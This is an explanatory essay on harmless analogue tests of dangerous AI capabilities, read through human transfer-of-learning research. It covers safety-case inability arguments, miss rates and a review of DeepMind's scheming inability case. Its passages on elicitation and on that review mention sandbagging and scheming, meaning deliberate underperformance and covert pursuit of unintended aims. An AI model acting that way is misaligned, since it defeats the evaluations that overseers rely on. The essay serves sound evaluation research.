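# Transfer of learning in people and harmless analogue tests of dangerous AI capabilities

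## Harmless stand-ins for hazardous tasks, and transfer of learning

Before releasing an advanced AI model, developers usually test whether it could help someone do serious harm. Most of these models are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and, with the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer. The abilities that worry developers most include helping to make biological or chemical weapons and breaking into protected computer systems. Tests for these abilities are called dangerous capability evaluations, and the evaluators who run them may work for the developer or an outside organization.

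Evaluators care about some dangerous tasks that they cannot safely or lawfully have a model perform. Such a task is called the *hazardous task*. Evaluators usually score the model on a harmless task that resembles it, called the *analogue* (many authors write "proxy task"), and infer how well the model could perform the hazardous task. This inference depends on how much a result on one task reveals about another. Psychologists have studied a version of that problem in people for more than a century, and they have often found that skill carries from task to task much less than teachers hoped.

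### Why evaluators use analogues

The most obvious reason to use a harmless stand-in is that the real task is dangerous. A full test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon would produce one if the model succeeded. *Safety Cases* (2024), a study of how developers might justify the claim that an AI system is safe, therefore proposes safe proxy tasks in place of any direct test of weapon-making. The law also restricts direct tests. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975, forbids its member states to develop such weapons, and many countries criminalize private attempts. Breaking into a computer without its owner's permission is also an offence in most places.

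A realistic test could also harm people or use them without their consent. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, name weapons development, sophisticated cyberattacks and misinformation campaigns as tasks that raise clear ethical and security concerns if researchers measure performance on them directly. A realistic trial of a misinformation campaign, for example, would have to deceive members of the public who never agreed to take part.

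Even an evaluator with no such scruples would struggle to test the whole process because it is so long. In *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (RAND, 2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, describes getting information out of a model as one small step on a long path. An attacker would still need to obtain materials, design, build and test the agent, and release it. She says the end-to-end risk is really hard to test, and that her team and others rely on "snapshots" of parts of the path.

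Evaluators built such a snapshot in biology for Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a model that writes software. Specialists picked 15 low-risk organisms with properties similar to those of dangerous ones and wrote laboratory procedures for them. From these procedures, the evaluators drew 400 multiple-choice questions, some of which ask the model to spot a missing step. This analogue differs from the hazardous task in two ways, because the organisms are harmless and the model answers written questions without anyone doing laboratory work.

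Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) closed the second of those gaps in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together model the production of a virus, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. All of them could use the ordinary internet, and about half also had access to AI models. An ethics board approved the protocol. The trial measured what people could do with a model's help, whereas Meta's questions measured the model alone. It was still a simplified analogue, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and its stock and split the work into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding from it that a participant could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project.

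In computer security the usual analogue is the capture-the-flag challenge. Organisers hide a short string of characters in a computer system built for the purpose, and the contestant must find and exploit a weakness in the system to read it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) notes the practical advantage that a computer can do the marking, since the contestant either has the string or does not. Meta gave its model 40 such challenges from past competitions. It also listed what they leave out, including defenders who respond to an intruder and the security controls of a real corporate network, and called its security tests "partial proxies". The law is less of an obstacle in security than in biology, because evaluators may attack machines that they own. They could in principle build and attack a far more realistic network, so a security analogue can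 probably come much closer to its hazardous task than a biological one can.

### Transfer of learning

*Transfer of learning* is the effect of learning one task on performance of another. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, give the example of a driver who has learned to drive a car and who then learns to drive a truck more quickly. The effect can also be harmful. People who take up a second language often carry over the word order of their first, and Perkins and Salomon call this negative transfer. They add that no sharp line divides transfer from ordinary learning, since even a pupil who shows on Tuesday what she learned on Monday has coped with some change of circumstances. The term earns its keep when the change is big enough for the outcome to be in doubt, as when a pupil who writes grammatically in an English test may or may not speak that way at home. (Machine-learning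 researchers use the similar phrase "transfer learning" for training a model on one task so that it learns another more easily.)

*Near transfer* occurs between closely similar tasks, and *far transfer* between tasks that differ greatly in content or setting. Going from a car to a small truck is near transfer. Both have a steering wheel and gears and use the same roads, so a car driver can drive the truck almost without thinking. Perkins and Salomon's example of far transfer is a chess player who applies the maxim "control the centre" to politics or investment. They find near transfer much more likely. They also say that "near" and "far" are intuitive notions with no strict measure of distance, which makes it hard to judge whether a harmless analogue is near enough to the hazardous task.

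A task's *surface features* are its topic, wording and setting. Its *structure* is the relations and steps that determine the solution. Two tasks can share one but not the other. Scaling a recipe from four people to six and mixing 50% more paint for a larger wall are the same proportion problem with different surface features. Two exam questions about trains, one on speed and one on the number of ways to seat the passengers, share surface features but almost no structure.

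People often fail to notice that two tasks share a structure when their surface details differ. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves rings of different sizes among three pegs. Researchers wrote a version with logically identical rules, in which three monsters pass crystal globes of different sizes to one another. Perkins and Salomon report that people who have worked on one version usually do not recognise the connection or carry their strategy over to the other, though they can once somebody points it out. Perkins and Salomon leave open whether this is near or far transfer, because the structures nearly coincide but the surface details differ so much. Theorists have disagreed about how much tasks must share, and at what level of abstraction, since Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed in 1901 that transfer depends on "identical elements", the parts that two tasks have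 in common.

Meta's two analogues take opposite approaches here. The biology questions change the surface of the task by replacing the dangerous organism with a safe one, but are meant to keep the structure of the laboratory work. The capture-the-flag challenges keep much of the surface of a real intrusion, including the same tools and kinds of software flaw, but simplify its structure, since a real attacker has to carry out many connected steps over a long period while someone may be watching.

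### Practice that carries over and scores that predict

Transfer research mostly asks whether practising task A improves performance on task B. An evaluator who uses an analogue instead wants to know whether a score on A predicts the score on B, whatever the cause of the link. This is called *cross-task prediction*. Goemans and colleagues define proxy tasks in these terms, as feasible tasks on which performance correlates with the capability of concern. They allow that a challenge may be a good proxy because it resembles the steps of a real attack, or because it predicts success at those steps for some other reason.

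Scores on one task can predict scores on another even if practising the first does not improve the second. In an invented example, a college gives its new students a vocabulary test marked out of 100 and an arithmetic test marked out of 40. Students who score about 60 in vocabulary average 26 in arithmetic, and students who score about 80 average 32. The vocabulary score therefore helps predict the arithmetic score, perhaps because both reflect good schooling. The college then has the students who scored about 60 practise vocabulary for a month. Their vocabulary scores rise to about 80, but their arithmetic average stays at 26.

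Conversely, transfer can be strong even when scores on the first task do not predict performance on the second. Suppose people who can already drive a car need half as many truck lessons as people who cannot. If all of a haulage firm's applicants this year passed their car test with marks between 90 and 95, the firm cannot use those marks to predict which of them will handle a truck well.

Scores on analogue tests may therefore still be informative, even though training on one task rarely helps people with another. Practising vocabulary would not raise the students' arithmetic marks, but the vocabulary test still separated the stronger students from the weaker ones. Equally, a strong correlation between two scores is not evidence that teaching one skill would teach the other. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that performance on proxy tasks does not always predict outcomes in real decisions, and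 they want researchers to show that each proxy does so before anyone relies on it.

The question of practice also applies to AI models because of how they acquire their skills. In the college example, after the month of vocabulary drill, a tutor who meets a student with 80 in vocabulary and looks up the old averages will expect 32 in arithmetic, which is 6 marks too high. The drill raised vocabulary scores but not arithmetic scores, so the old relation no longer holds. A developer can likewise raise a model's score on an analogue, on purpose or by accident, if the training material includes many capture-the-flag challenges or many questions like those in the biology test. Whether the higher score then indicates anything about the hazardous task depends on whether that training transferred.

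Poor transfer can also make a model look less capable than it is, which is the more worrying error for an evaluator. A model may have learned much from material close to the hazardous task and little from material close to the analogue. If its skill is tied to the surface form in which it was learned, as people's skill at the ring puzzle tends to be, the model will do badly on the harmless version of a task even though it could manage the dangerous one.

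Transfer also matters when evaluators train the model themselves as part of the test. This training is a form of *elicitation*, which means trying to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools or extra training. *Safety Cases* recommends checking whether a model still fails the proxy task after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, in this case examples of people doing the proxy task. If the model now passes, the evaluators have to decide whether fine-tuning uncovered an ability the model already had or only taught it the proxy task. If it only taught the proxy task, the pass is little evidence about the hazardous task unless the new skill carries over.

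### False alarms and false reassurance

A harmless analogue gives a *false alarm* when a model passes it but cannot do the hazardous task. Tests of factual knowledge are prone to false alarms because doing a task takes more than knowing about it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer's test of its model on the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. It cautions that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate an operational ability to make chemical weapons. Meta compared four models on the same chemistry questions, and they got roughly two thirds to three quarters of them right. Meta still placed its own model in a "moderate" risk band.

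*False reassurance* occurs when the model fails the analogue but can do the hazardous task. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the hidden assumptions of AI evaluations, states that to rule this out, success on the proxy task must be necessary for success on the dangerous one. This condition fails if there is another way to do the dangerous task that the evaluators did not anticipate. For example, a burglar who fails a lock-picking test might still get into a house through an open window. The paper finds the condition especially hard to justify for AI systems that act on their own, since they may take routes that no human attacker would use and that need no competence at the proxy task.

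A model with the skill to pass an analogue test can still fail it because it partly refuses the task or because the test set-up limits it. One model that Meta tested for comparison sometimes gave general advice on how to solve a security challenge without taking the steps itself. Meta suggests that these partial refusals may have contributed to the model's score of zero on the hardest group of challenges. Meta also gave every model only two basic tools, and acknowledges that richer ones might have revealed abilities that the test missed.

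False reassurance does more harm than a false alarm, because it may put a dangerous model into the hands of the public, whereas a false alarm may delay a useful product or restrict it unnecessarily. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar argument about studies that overlook the help a model gives to a malicious user. They hold that missing such an effect is more harmful than a false alarm, and that researchers should therefore plan larger studies and should not treat "no significant difference" as proof of safety.

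False reassurance is also the only one of the two errors that can undermine an *inability argument*, the argument that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm. The argument relies on the model having failed an analogue, and a false alarm can occur only when a model passes. How far the argument can be trusted therefore depends on the *miss rate*, the probability that a model able to do the hazardous task fails the analogue.

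## How a failed analogue is used to argue that a model lacks a capability

A developer who cites a model's low scores on dangerous capability tests as a reason to release it is making an inability argument, usually without writing it down. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, worked with Goemans and colleagues on *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which makes this point and introduces a written version that others can check. The template covers part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways.

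### From a feared attack to a test score

Goemans and colleagues start from the claim they want to support, that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They break it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test to provide evidence about it. They rely on monitoring after release to catch new kinds of attack, because nobody can write a test for an attack they haven't thought of.

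For familiar kinds of attack, they write *risk models*, each specifying an attacker, a method and a target. In their worked example, someone with no technical expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI model cannot raise this person's skill to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or higher. Developers need not test every risk model they can imagine, but they should test at least the easiest ones, since an AI model that cannot help with the simplest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.

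The evaluators then derive analogues from each risk model. For the infrastructure example, Goemans and colleagues propose two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them, each with a pass mark. Ideally, the evaluators set each mark by giving the same challenges to non-experts and apprentices who have only an internet search engine, and measuring how each group scores.

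In a test, the AI model may work alone, with hints from an evaluator, or in conversation with a person who is trying to solve the challenge. A test in one setting cannot replace tests in the others. An attacker with some technical skill could build an automated agent around the model, and that agent might achieve more than the attacker could by typing questions into a chat window.

If the scores stay below the pass mark in every setting, the developer concludes that the model cannot do the challenges, that it therefore cannot help a non-expert attack infrastructure, and that this risk model is therefore no cause for concern. Goemans and colleagues call the crucial step *substitution*, in which the developer replaces the claim that the model is poor at finding flaws with a claim about something similar, that the model scores badly on challenges about finding flaws. This replacement is legitimate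 only if the challenges represent real conditions well enough, which the template lists as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

*Safety Cases* applies the same reasoning to any hazard, and its examples, which are illustrations rather than recommended tests, show how different a test can be from the dangerous task it is used to rule out. For the danger that terrorists get weapon instructions from a chatbot, the example is a written test on bioweapon development with a threshold of 50%. For the danger that an AI system survives and copies itself on the internet while accumulating money, the example is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs.

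*Safety Cases* also sets two conditions that no test score can establish. The model must remain incapable for as long as it is in use, even as people modify it, and the evaluators must be about as good as real attackers at thinking up ways to cause harm.

### The premises

For a single analogue, the argument comes down to four premises:

1. The analogue is no harder than the hazardous task.
2. A model able to do the hazardous task would show that ability on the analogue.
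3. The evaluators' elicitation was adequate.
4. The model failed the analogue.

The conclusion, that the model cannot do the hazardous task, follows from premises 2 to 4 alone. Premise 1 supports premise 2, because a model that can do the hazardous task may well fail a harder analogue, and premise 2 would then be false.

The analogue must be linked to the dangerous task as well as easier than it, and premise 2 asserts such a link. Naming the capital of Mongolia is easier than replacing a car's clutch, but plenty of good mechanics could not name it, so a garage learns nothing about an applicant's skill from a wrong answer. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) states the whole argument as one premise on which safety cases often rely: a model that does not demonstrate a capability in evaluations likely cannot cause harm with it. The strength of the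 argument depends on how likely this is.

Evaluators pick the analogue themselves, and they can pick one that is too hard. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) warn in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that a developer's team hoping to show that its model is safe may drift towards tasks unlikely to bring out the dangerous ability. Their checklist for such teams includes the case of someone who notices that the chosen analogue is particularly difficult and swaps it for an easier one. Goemans and colleagues raise the same worry about commercial pressure and recommend that outsiders validate the choice of tasks.

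Elicitation is inadequate whenever the model could have done better than it did. The model may have refused part of the task, lacked suitable tools or deliberately underperformed (*sandbagging*). *Safety Cases* acknowledges that its fine-tuning check can miss an ability if the model can do the task only by a method absent from the human demonstrations. Goemans and colleagues add that a hostile state might have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private collection of software flaws, and could use it to elicit abilities that the evaluators missed. They suggest conservative pass marks to allow for this.

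### Why failures of transfer threaten the second premise

The research on people bears most directly on premise 2, that a capable model would show its ability on the analogue. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether someone has mastered the Tower of Hanoi, the ring puzzle that Perkins and Salomon discuss, but is allowed to test her only on the version with monsters and globes. If she does badly, the evaluator could conclude that she does not know the strategy when she knows it but has not seen that it applies.

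A language model that learned a laboratory technique from texts about dangerous organisms could fail a test of the same technique on harmless ones. An attacker has no reason to disguise the task and would ask about it in the form the model learned.

People can usually apply the strategy from one puzzle to the other once someone points out the connection, so an evaluator can reduce the danger by giving the model the same kind of hint. Poor transfer in people also doesn't establish that models transfer poorly, since models learn differently and from far more material. The human findings are still a reason not to take premise 2 for granted, and a developer who relies on it should produce evidence for it.

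Such evidence is indirect because nobody can run the hazardous task and compare. Goemans and colleagues suggest expert judgement, experiments with people of known skill, and "prediction evals", which test how accurately someone can forecast a model's results under untested conditions. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers first check that the analogue predicts performance on similar tasks that are safe to run. This is sensible, but an analogue that predicts performance on safe tasks may still fail to predict it on the hazardous one.

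### What a failure is worth

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as either true or false, and they suggest that later work should attach probabilities. If a developer were 95% sure of each of the four premises, and the doubts were independent, the probability that all four held would be only 81%. Barrett and colleagues did a similar calculation for the part of the template on monitoring new attacks. To be 95% confident in a conclusion that rested on seven components, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each one. They note that the method assumes the components are independent and all necessary, which may make the result too pessimistic.

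A more direct way to interpret a failed analogue is to use the miss rate, the probability that a capable model fails it. This rate covers every reason a capable model might fail, whether the analogue was too hard, the ability did not carry over, or the elicitation was poor. To estimate how likely the model is to be capable despite failing, an evaluator also needs the probability that it was capable before the result was known and the probability that an incapable model fails.

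In an invented example, evaluators think before the test that there is a 20% chance the model can do the hazardous task, and an incapable model fails the analogue 90% of the time. Among 1,000 such models, 200 would be capable and 800 would not, and 720 of the incapable ones would fail. The number of capable models that also fail depends on the miss rate.

| Miss rate | Capable models that fail (of 200) | Incapable models that fail (of 800) | Chance that a model which failed is capable |
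|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |
| 0.40 | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 140 | 720 | 16% |
| 0.90 | 180 | 720 | 20% |

With a miss rate of 0.05, a failure cuts the probability of danger from 20% to 10 in 730, or about 1.4%. With a miss rate of 0.40 it only halves the probability, and at 0.70 it lowers it only slightly. At 0.90, capable and incapable models fail equally often, so a failure leaves the probability at 20%. The observed result is a failure in all four rows.

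The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. An evaluator who began with a 50% probability that the model has the capability would still put it at 31% after the model failed a test with a miss rate of 0.40. The starting probability has to come from outside the test, such as from the performance of earlier models or of similar models from other developers, and it is open to dispute.

The miss rate need not be the same for every capable model. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a theoretical model in which every danger lies on a single scale of severity. They assume that an AI system always fails tests above its true level, $y_t$. The evaluator's estimate, $\hat{y}$, is the most severe level at which the system has passed a test, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If $r(u)$ is the sensitivity of the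 tests at severity $u$, the probability that the estimate falls short of a danger threshold $y^*$ that the system has really crossed is

$$P(\hat{y} < y^*) = \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between the threshold and the system's true level. If the sensitivity is 1 throughout, the same tests miss a system one unit past the threshold 37% of the time and a system three units past it only 5% of the time. They are therefore most likely to miss a model that has only just become dangerous. Bova and colleagues say that putting accurate numbers into the formula will usually be hard, and their assumption that false alarms never happen is unrealistic for many analogues. But the formula supports the AI Security Institute's advice that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the danger threshold.

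### Several failures in a row

Evaluators usually run more than one test. Suppose a model fails three analogues, each with a miss rate of 0.40. If the misses are independent, a capable model fails all three with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so about 13 of the 200 capable models would do so. An incapable model fails all three with probability 0.729, so about 583 of the 800 incapable models would. A model that fails all three therefore has about a 2% chance of being capable.

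If the three tests always miss the capability together, the second and third add no evidence and the chance stays at 10%. This would happen if every miss had the same cause. All three analogues might substitute harmless material for the dangerous material in the same way, so that a model that does not recognise the substitution in one does not recognise it in the others. Or the evaluators might have used the same inadequate tools in all three tests.

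Real sets of tests lie between these extremes, and the number of failed tests does not show where. Failures on twenty capture-the-flag challenges from one competition may be weaker evidence than failures on three analogues that differ in topic, format and tools. Poor transfer would probably affect several tests at once, because evaluators make every analogue harmless, often in similar ways.

### Why a pass is weaker evidence, and why easier tests help

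A pass is cause for concern but does not prove that a model is dangerous. With the same invented figures and a miss rate of 0.40, 120 capable models and 80 incapable ones pass the analogue, so a pass raises the probability of danger from 20% to 60%.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *dangerous capability tests should be harder*, describes the result as a "weird one-directionality" in which a model that fails is probably safe, but one that succeeds may or may not be dangerous. In its example, a study finds that an AI model helps people with laboratory challenges. Some biosecurity experts would be alarmed, but others could still raise credible objections. According to the essay, companies have responded by replacing tests that newer models pass with harder ones.

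Harder tests produce fewer false alarms, but they weaken the inability argument, because each added difficulty is another reason a capable model might fail. Developers should therefore use different tests to show danger than to show safety. The best analogue for showing safety is an easy one made of steps that the hazardous task requires.

Suppose an easier analogue has a miss rate of only 0.02, but incapable models fail it just half the time. Of the 1,000 models, 4 capable and 400 incapable ones fail, so a failure lowers the probability of danger to 1%, compared with 10% for the harder analogue. But the other 400 incapable models pass, so a pass raises the probability only to 33%.

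The advantage depends on the step being indispensable, since an attacker may supply a missing step himself or get it from another program. The template of Goemans and colleagues assumes that finding flaws and exploiting them are both necessary, so under it a failure on either set of challenges rules out the risk model. An attacker who cannot exploit a flaw gains nothing by finding it. It is less clear that he must find one, since he might exploit a flaw that someone else has published.

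Testing a necessary step also reduces the problem of transfer, provided that the analogue contains the step itself. If a real intrusion and a test both require the model to read the same kind of server log, the skill barely has to transfer. If the evaluators have rewritten the step to make it harmless, transfer is in doubt again.

*Safety Cases* makes a similar recommendation based on the *margin of safety*, the distance between what a model can do and what would be dangerous. It proposes testing easier versions of a task, and component parts of it, to see how far short the model falls. If the model fails the easy version, there is room for errors in the test and for later improvements in the tools that people build around the model. The paper therefore rates the maximum strength of inability arguments as "strong", but it rates their scalability, how well they hold up for more powerful models,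 as "weak". A system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. Models pass the easy tests long before that point, and the developer then has to rely on harder analogues with higher miss rates.

### An outside review of a real case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument concluding that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of a developer arguing for its own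 product, so their verdict may be harsher than a neutral review's. They also held the case to the standard of a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one.

DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and *situational awareness*, which is knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it, to do severe harm. Its researchers gave the model harmless tasks meant to require each ability. As with the two sets of security challenges, lacking either ability would be enough to conclude that the model could not do severe harm by scheming.

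For each claim, the reviewers considered whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. The evaluator in the worked example makes the same comparison, between the 0.90 for incapable models and the miss rate. The reviewers graded the support in words rather than publishing numbers, because the likelihoods were too subjective and the tasks overlapped too much.

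They found "moderate confirmation" that the stealth tasks reflect the ability that real scheming would require, but only "weak confirmation" that a model which fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness. They accepted with moderate confidence that the model had done poorly on both sets of tasks. But they found only weak support for the two conclusions DeepMind needed, that the model lacked the stealth and the awareness that matter in actual use.

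The doubts were therefore mainly about premise 2 and much less about the scores. The reviewers point out that a model could fail the awareness tasks because it lacks persistence or skill with tools, even if it has some of the awareness that matters. It might also gain awareness in real use from stored memory or from information in its instructions, which the tasks hardly covered. DeepMind had acknowledged part of this, noting that the stealth tasks might be too hard or too specific and might not generalise to sabotage of code or research. The reviewers credit the company with being unusually open about such weaknesses but think it had not resolved them.

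The reviewers also found that nine of the eleven awareness tasks depended on the same ability, and they estimated that the eleven amounted to about three distinct tests. Anything that caused a capable model to fail one of the nine would probably make it fail most of the others.

The review also disputed that the two abilities are necessary. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had concealed anything. The update had privileged access, and ordinary controls failed to stop it. If a model with similar access could do comparable damage in the open, its failure on a stealth test would be little reassurance, even if the test measured stealth well. DeepMind could fairly reply that its argument concerned scheming, not accidents, but the example still counts against its supporting claim that humans under normal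 oversight cannot cause severe harm.

DeepMind's case needed the model to lack only one of the two abilities, so if one claim failed, the other should still support it. The reviewers recommended an argument that requires both claims, because they thought a model with stealth but no awareness could still do severe harm if its instructions supplied the information it needed. The two claims are also not fully independent, since both rest on testing by analogue and a flaw in that method could make both false at once.

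## Theories of transfer and measures of distance between tasks

A model that can do a hazardous task would show its ability on a harmless analogue only if enough of that ability carries over from one task to the other. Psychologists have proposed several theories of what carries over in people. These theories differ on how unlike the hazardous task an analogue can be before failing it is only weak evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

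### General powers, shared parts and principles

The oldest theory of transfer, *formal discipline*, compares the mind to a muscle that studying Latin or mathematics strengthens for any other task. Taatgen (2013), in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, finds the idea in Plato's *Republic*. If it were right, the topic of an analogue test would hardly matter. An evaluator could give a model hard chess problems and, if it failed them, conclude that it could not plan a cyberattack either.

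Practice often builds a skill much narrower than a general ability. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes a college student who practised remembering strings of digits for well over a year. He could manage about seven digits at the start and more than 70 at the end. He improved by using knowledge he already had to group the digits into chunks that meant something to him, not by strengthening his memory in general.

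At the other extreme, Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements holds that learning transfers only through parts that two tasks share. In Taatgen's example, Latin makes French easier to learn because many of the words are similar, not because Latin trains the mind. An evaluator who accepted this theory would list the parts of the analogue and of the hazardous task and compare the lists.

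If a harmless analogue requires knowledge or skill that the hazardous task does not, failing the analogue is weaker evidence that a model cannot do the hazardous task, because the model may have failed only on the extra requirement. Making a task harmless can add such requirements. For example, if evaluators replace a dangerous organism with a harmless one, the model has to know how the harmless one behaves, which an attacker would not need to know.

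Thorndike left it unclear what counts as an element. The National Academies' *Transfer*, a chapter on training people for jobs, warns that the theory becomes circular if researchers use observed transfer to infer which elements the tasks share. Two experiments in the chapter show that how similar two tasks look is a poor guide to transfer between them. In one, by MacKay, people who spoke both English and German repeated a sentence 12 times, as fast as they could, and their time per sentence fell to about two seconds. They then said the sentence in the other language just as fast, although the sounds and muscle movements were different.

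Logan and Klapp gave people problems such as "does A + 2 = D?", which a beginner solves by counting forward through the alphabet. Each extra step of counting took 486 milliseconds at first and 45 milliseconds after 12 sessions of nearly 500 problems each. When the experimenters switched to ten new letters, the time per step rose most of the way back to its starting level.

People who practised alphabet problems memorised answers to particular problems, which were useless for new letters. Practice on a sentence carried over between English and German, even though the two versions look far less alike than two sets of alphabet problems. The bilingual speakers already knew the sounds of both languages well, so the only new thing to practise was the meaning, which both versions share. This suggests that an analogue need not match the hazardous task perfectly, but a capable model should have long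 since mastered any part of the analogue that the hazardous task lacks.

Charles Judd objected in 1908 that learners can also transfer a general principle. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* describes his study of boys throwing darts at an underwater target, in which an explanation of how water bends light helped only after the depth changed. Schwartz, Bransford and Sears (2005) illustrate the same idea with scissors in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*. One group memorises a letter name for each pair, and another learns why each pair has its shape (a long handle gives leverage for cutting hard materials, for example). Schwartz and colleagues assume, but do not report testing, that the second group would choose better scissors for an unfamiliar job.

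If Judd was right, a model that understands the reason for each step of a laboratory procedure should also be able to do the harmless version, and the harmless test would give false reassurance mainly about models that had learned the dangerous version by rote. Such a model is still a threat, though a smaller one if an attacker's circumstances differ from those in the memorised text.

### Counting shared steps

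Singley and Anderson defined identical elements precisely as *production rules*, if-then steps that specify an action to take in a given situation. "If the goal is to delete this line, then press control and K" is a production rule for the text editor Emacs. In the theory behind their work, a learner starts with instructions that she can put into words, such as a new driver's reminder to push in the clutch before moving the gear stick. Practice turns these instructions into production rules that she can follow without conscious thought.

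Singley and Anderson (1985), in *The transfer of text-editing skill*, tested the idea on secretarial school students who had never used a computer. The students corrected marked-up pages for three hours a day over six days. Some used Emacs, which displays a page of text, for all six days. Others spent the first four days on ED or EDT, older editors that show one line at a time, and the last two on Emacs. Some of those who began on a line editor switched to the other one after two days. Each student received instructions for the day's editor.

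To measure transfer, Singley and Anderson compared people who had switched to an editor with people who had used it all along:

$$\%\text{ transfer} = \frac{M_{\text{lrn}}(1) - M_{\text{trans}}(n)}{M_{\text{lrn}}(1) - M_{\text{lrn}}(n)} \times 100$$

Here $M_{\text{lrn}}(1)$ is the time per correction on day 1 for people who start with the editor, and $M_{\text{lrn}}(n)$ is the time on day $n$ for people who have used it since day 1. $M_{\text{trans}}(n)$ is the time on day $n$ for people who practised only a different editor before then. Beginners took 115 seconds per correction with ED. On day 3, people who had used ED throughout took 44 seconds, and people who had spent the first two days on EDT took 46. These times were 71 and 69 seconds faster than the beginners' time, so transfer was 69/71, or 97%. A score of 0% would mean that practice on the other editor had not helped, and a negative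 score would mean that it had slowed people down.

Singley and Anderson then wrote production rules for each editor and predicted transfer from the share of rules that two editors had in common, giving more weight to rules that people used more often. They predicted transfer in planning time, the pauses in which people worked out what to do, because most of the learning took place there. The table compares their predictions with the results and with the predictions of a later model by Taatgen.

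| Stage of the correction | Switch | Observed transfer | Predicted from shared rules | Taatgen's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the line | ED to EDT | 87% | 68% | 81% |
| Finding the line | EDT to ED | 91% | 75% | 90% |
| Finding the line | ED or EDT to Emacs | 61% | 39% | 66% |
| Changing the line | ED to EDT | 105% | 90% | 90% |
| Changing the line | EDT to ED | 99% | 85% | 92% |
| Changing the line | ED or EDT to Emacs | 62% | 27% | 57% |

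Predictions based on shared rules were too low in every row, by 14 to 35 percentage points, with the largest errors for the switch to Emacs, the least similar editor. But the predictions ranked the rows almost correctly. Only the two Emacs rows were out of order, and their observed values are nearly equal. *Transfer between text editors* (1987) reports another successful test of a production-rule model, which predicted training times for two screen editors that differed only in how the user gave commands. An evaluator might therefore count shared steps to choose the closest of several analogues, but the count would be a poor basis for estimating the miss rate.

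Singley and Anderson measured how fast people worked in a new text editor when they had instructions and time to practise, but an evaluator usually wants to know whether a model succeeds at all, often with no practice. Singley and Anderson also had a full list of the steps for each editor, based on a published analysis of how people edit text. Nobody has a comparable list of the steps a language model takes, which may differ from those of a human expert.

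Taatgen explains the missing transfer by proposing that the elements that transfer are smaller than whole rules. In his model, a rule combines general operations, such as comparing an item on the screen with one in memory, with details specific to the task, such as a particular keystroke. Someone who has learned to delete a line in ED already has the general part and needs only the new keystroke for Emacs. His predictions differ from the observed values by 6 or 7 points on average, compared with 20 for predictions based on shared rules. However, he built the model long after the results were public, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. Smaller elements also mean that any two tasks have more in common, which makes it harder to say in advance which analogues are too remote.

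His model also produces less transfer as practice goes on, because the learner moves from general combinations of operations to rules tied to one task. He cites limited evidence of the same pattern in people. If AI models behave this way, a model trained heavily on the hazardous task could be more likely to fail an analogue than a model that is less skilled at it. That would conflict with the formula of Bova and colleagues, in which tests become less likely to miss a system as it moves further past the danger threshold.

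### Analogy, and learning during the test

Production rules suit practised skills, whereas Dedre Gentner and Keith Holyoak developed theories of analogy to explain how people deal with unfamiliar problems. The solver recalls an earlier problem with the same structure, matches its parts to those of the new one, and adapts the old solution. Gentner holds that people carry over the relations between things rather than their surface properties. For example, someone who compares an atom to the solar system borrows the idea of small bodies circling a heavier one and ignores that the sun is hot and yellow.

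On this account, a harmless analogue may look completely different from the hazardous task as long as the two share a structure and the solver makes the connection. People often miss the connection. In Gick and Holyoak's radiation problem, for instance, few people used an earlier story that contained the solution until they had a hint. *A Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of how educators apply psychology, distinguishes the ability to reason about relations between examples from knowing when to do so. A model that learned the hazardous task directly could do it without recalling anything similar. The analogue would add that step, so the model could fail it and still be able to do the hazardous task.

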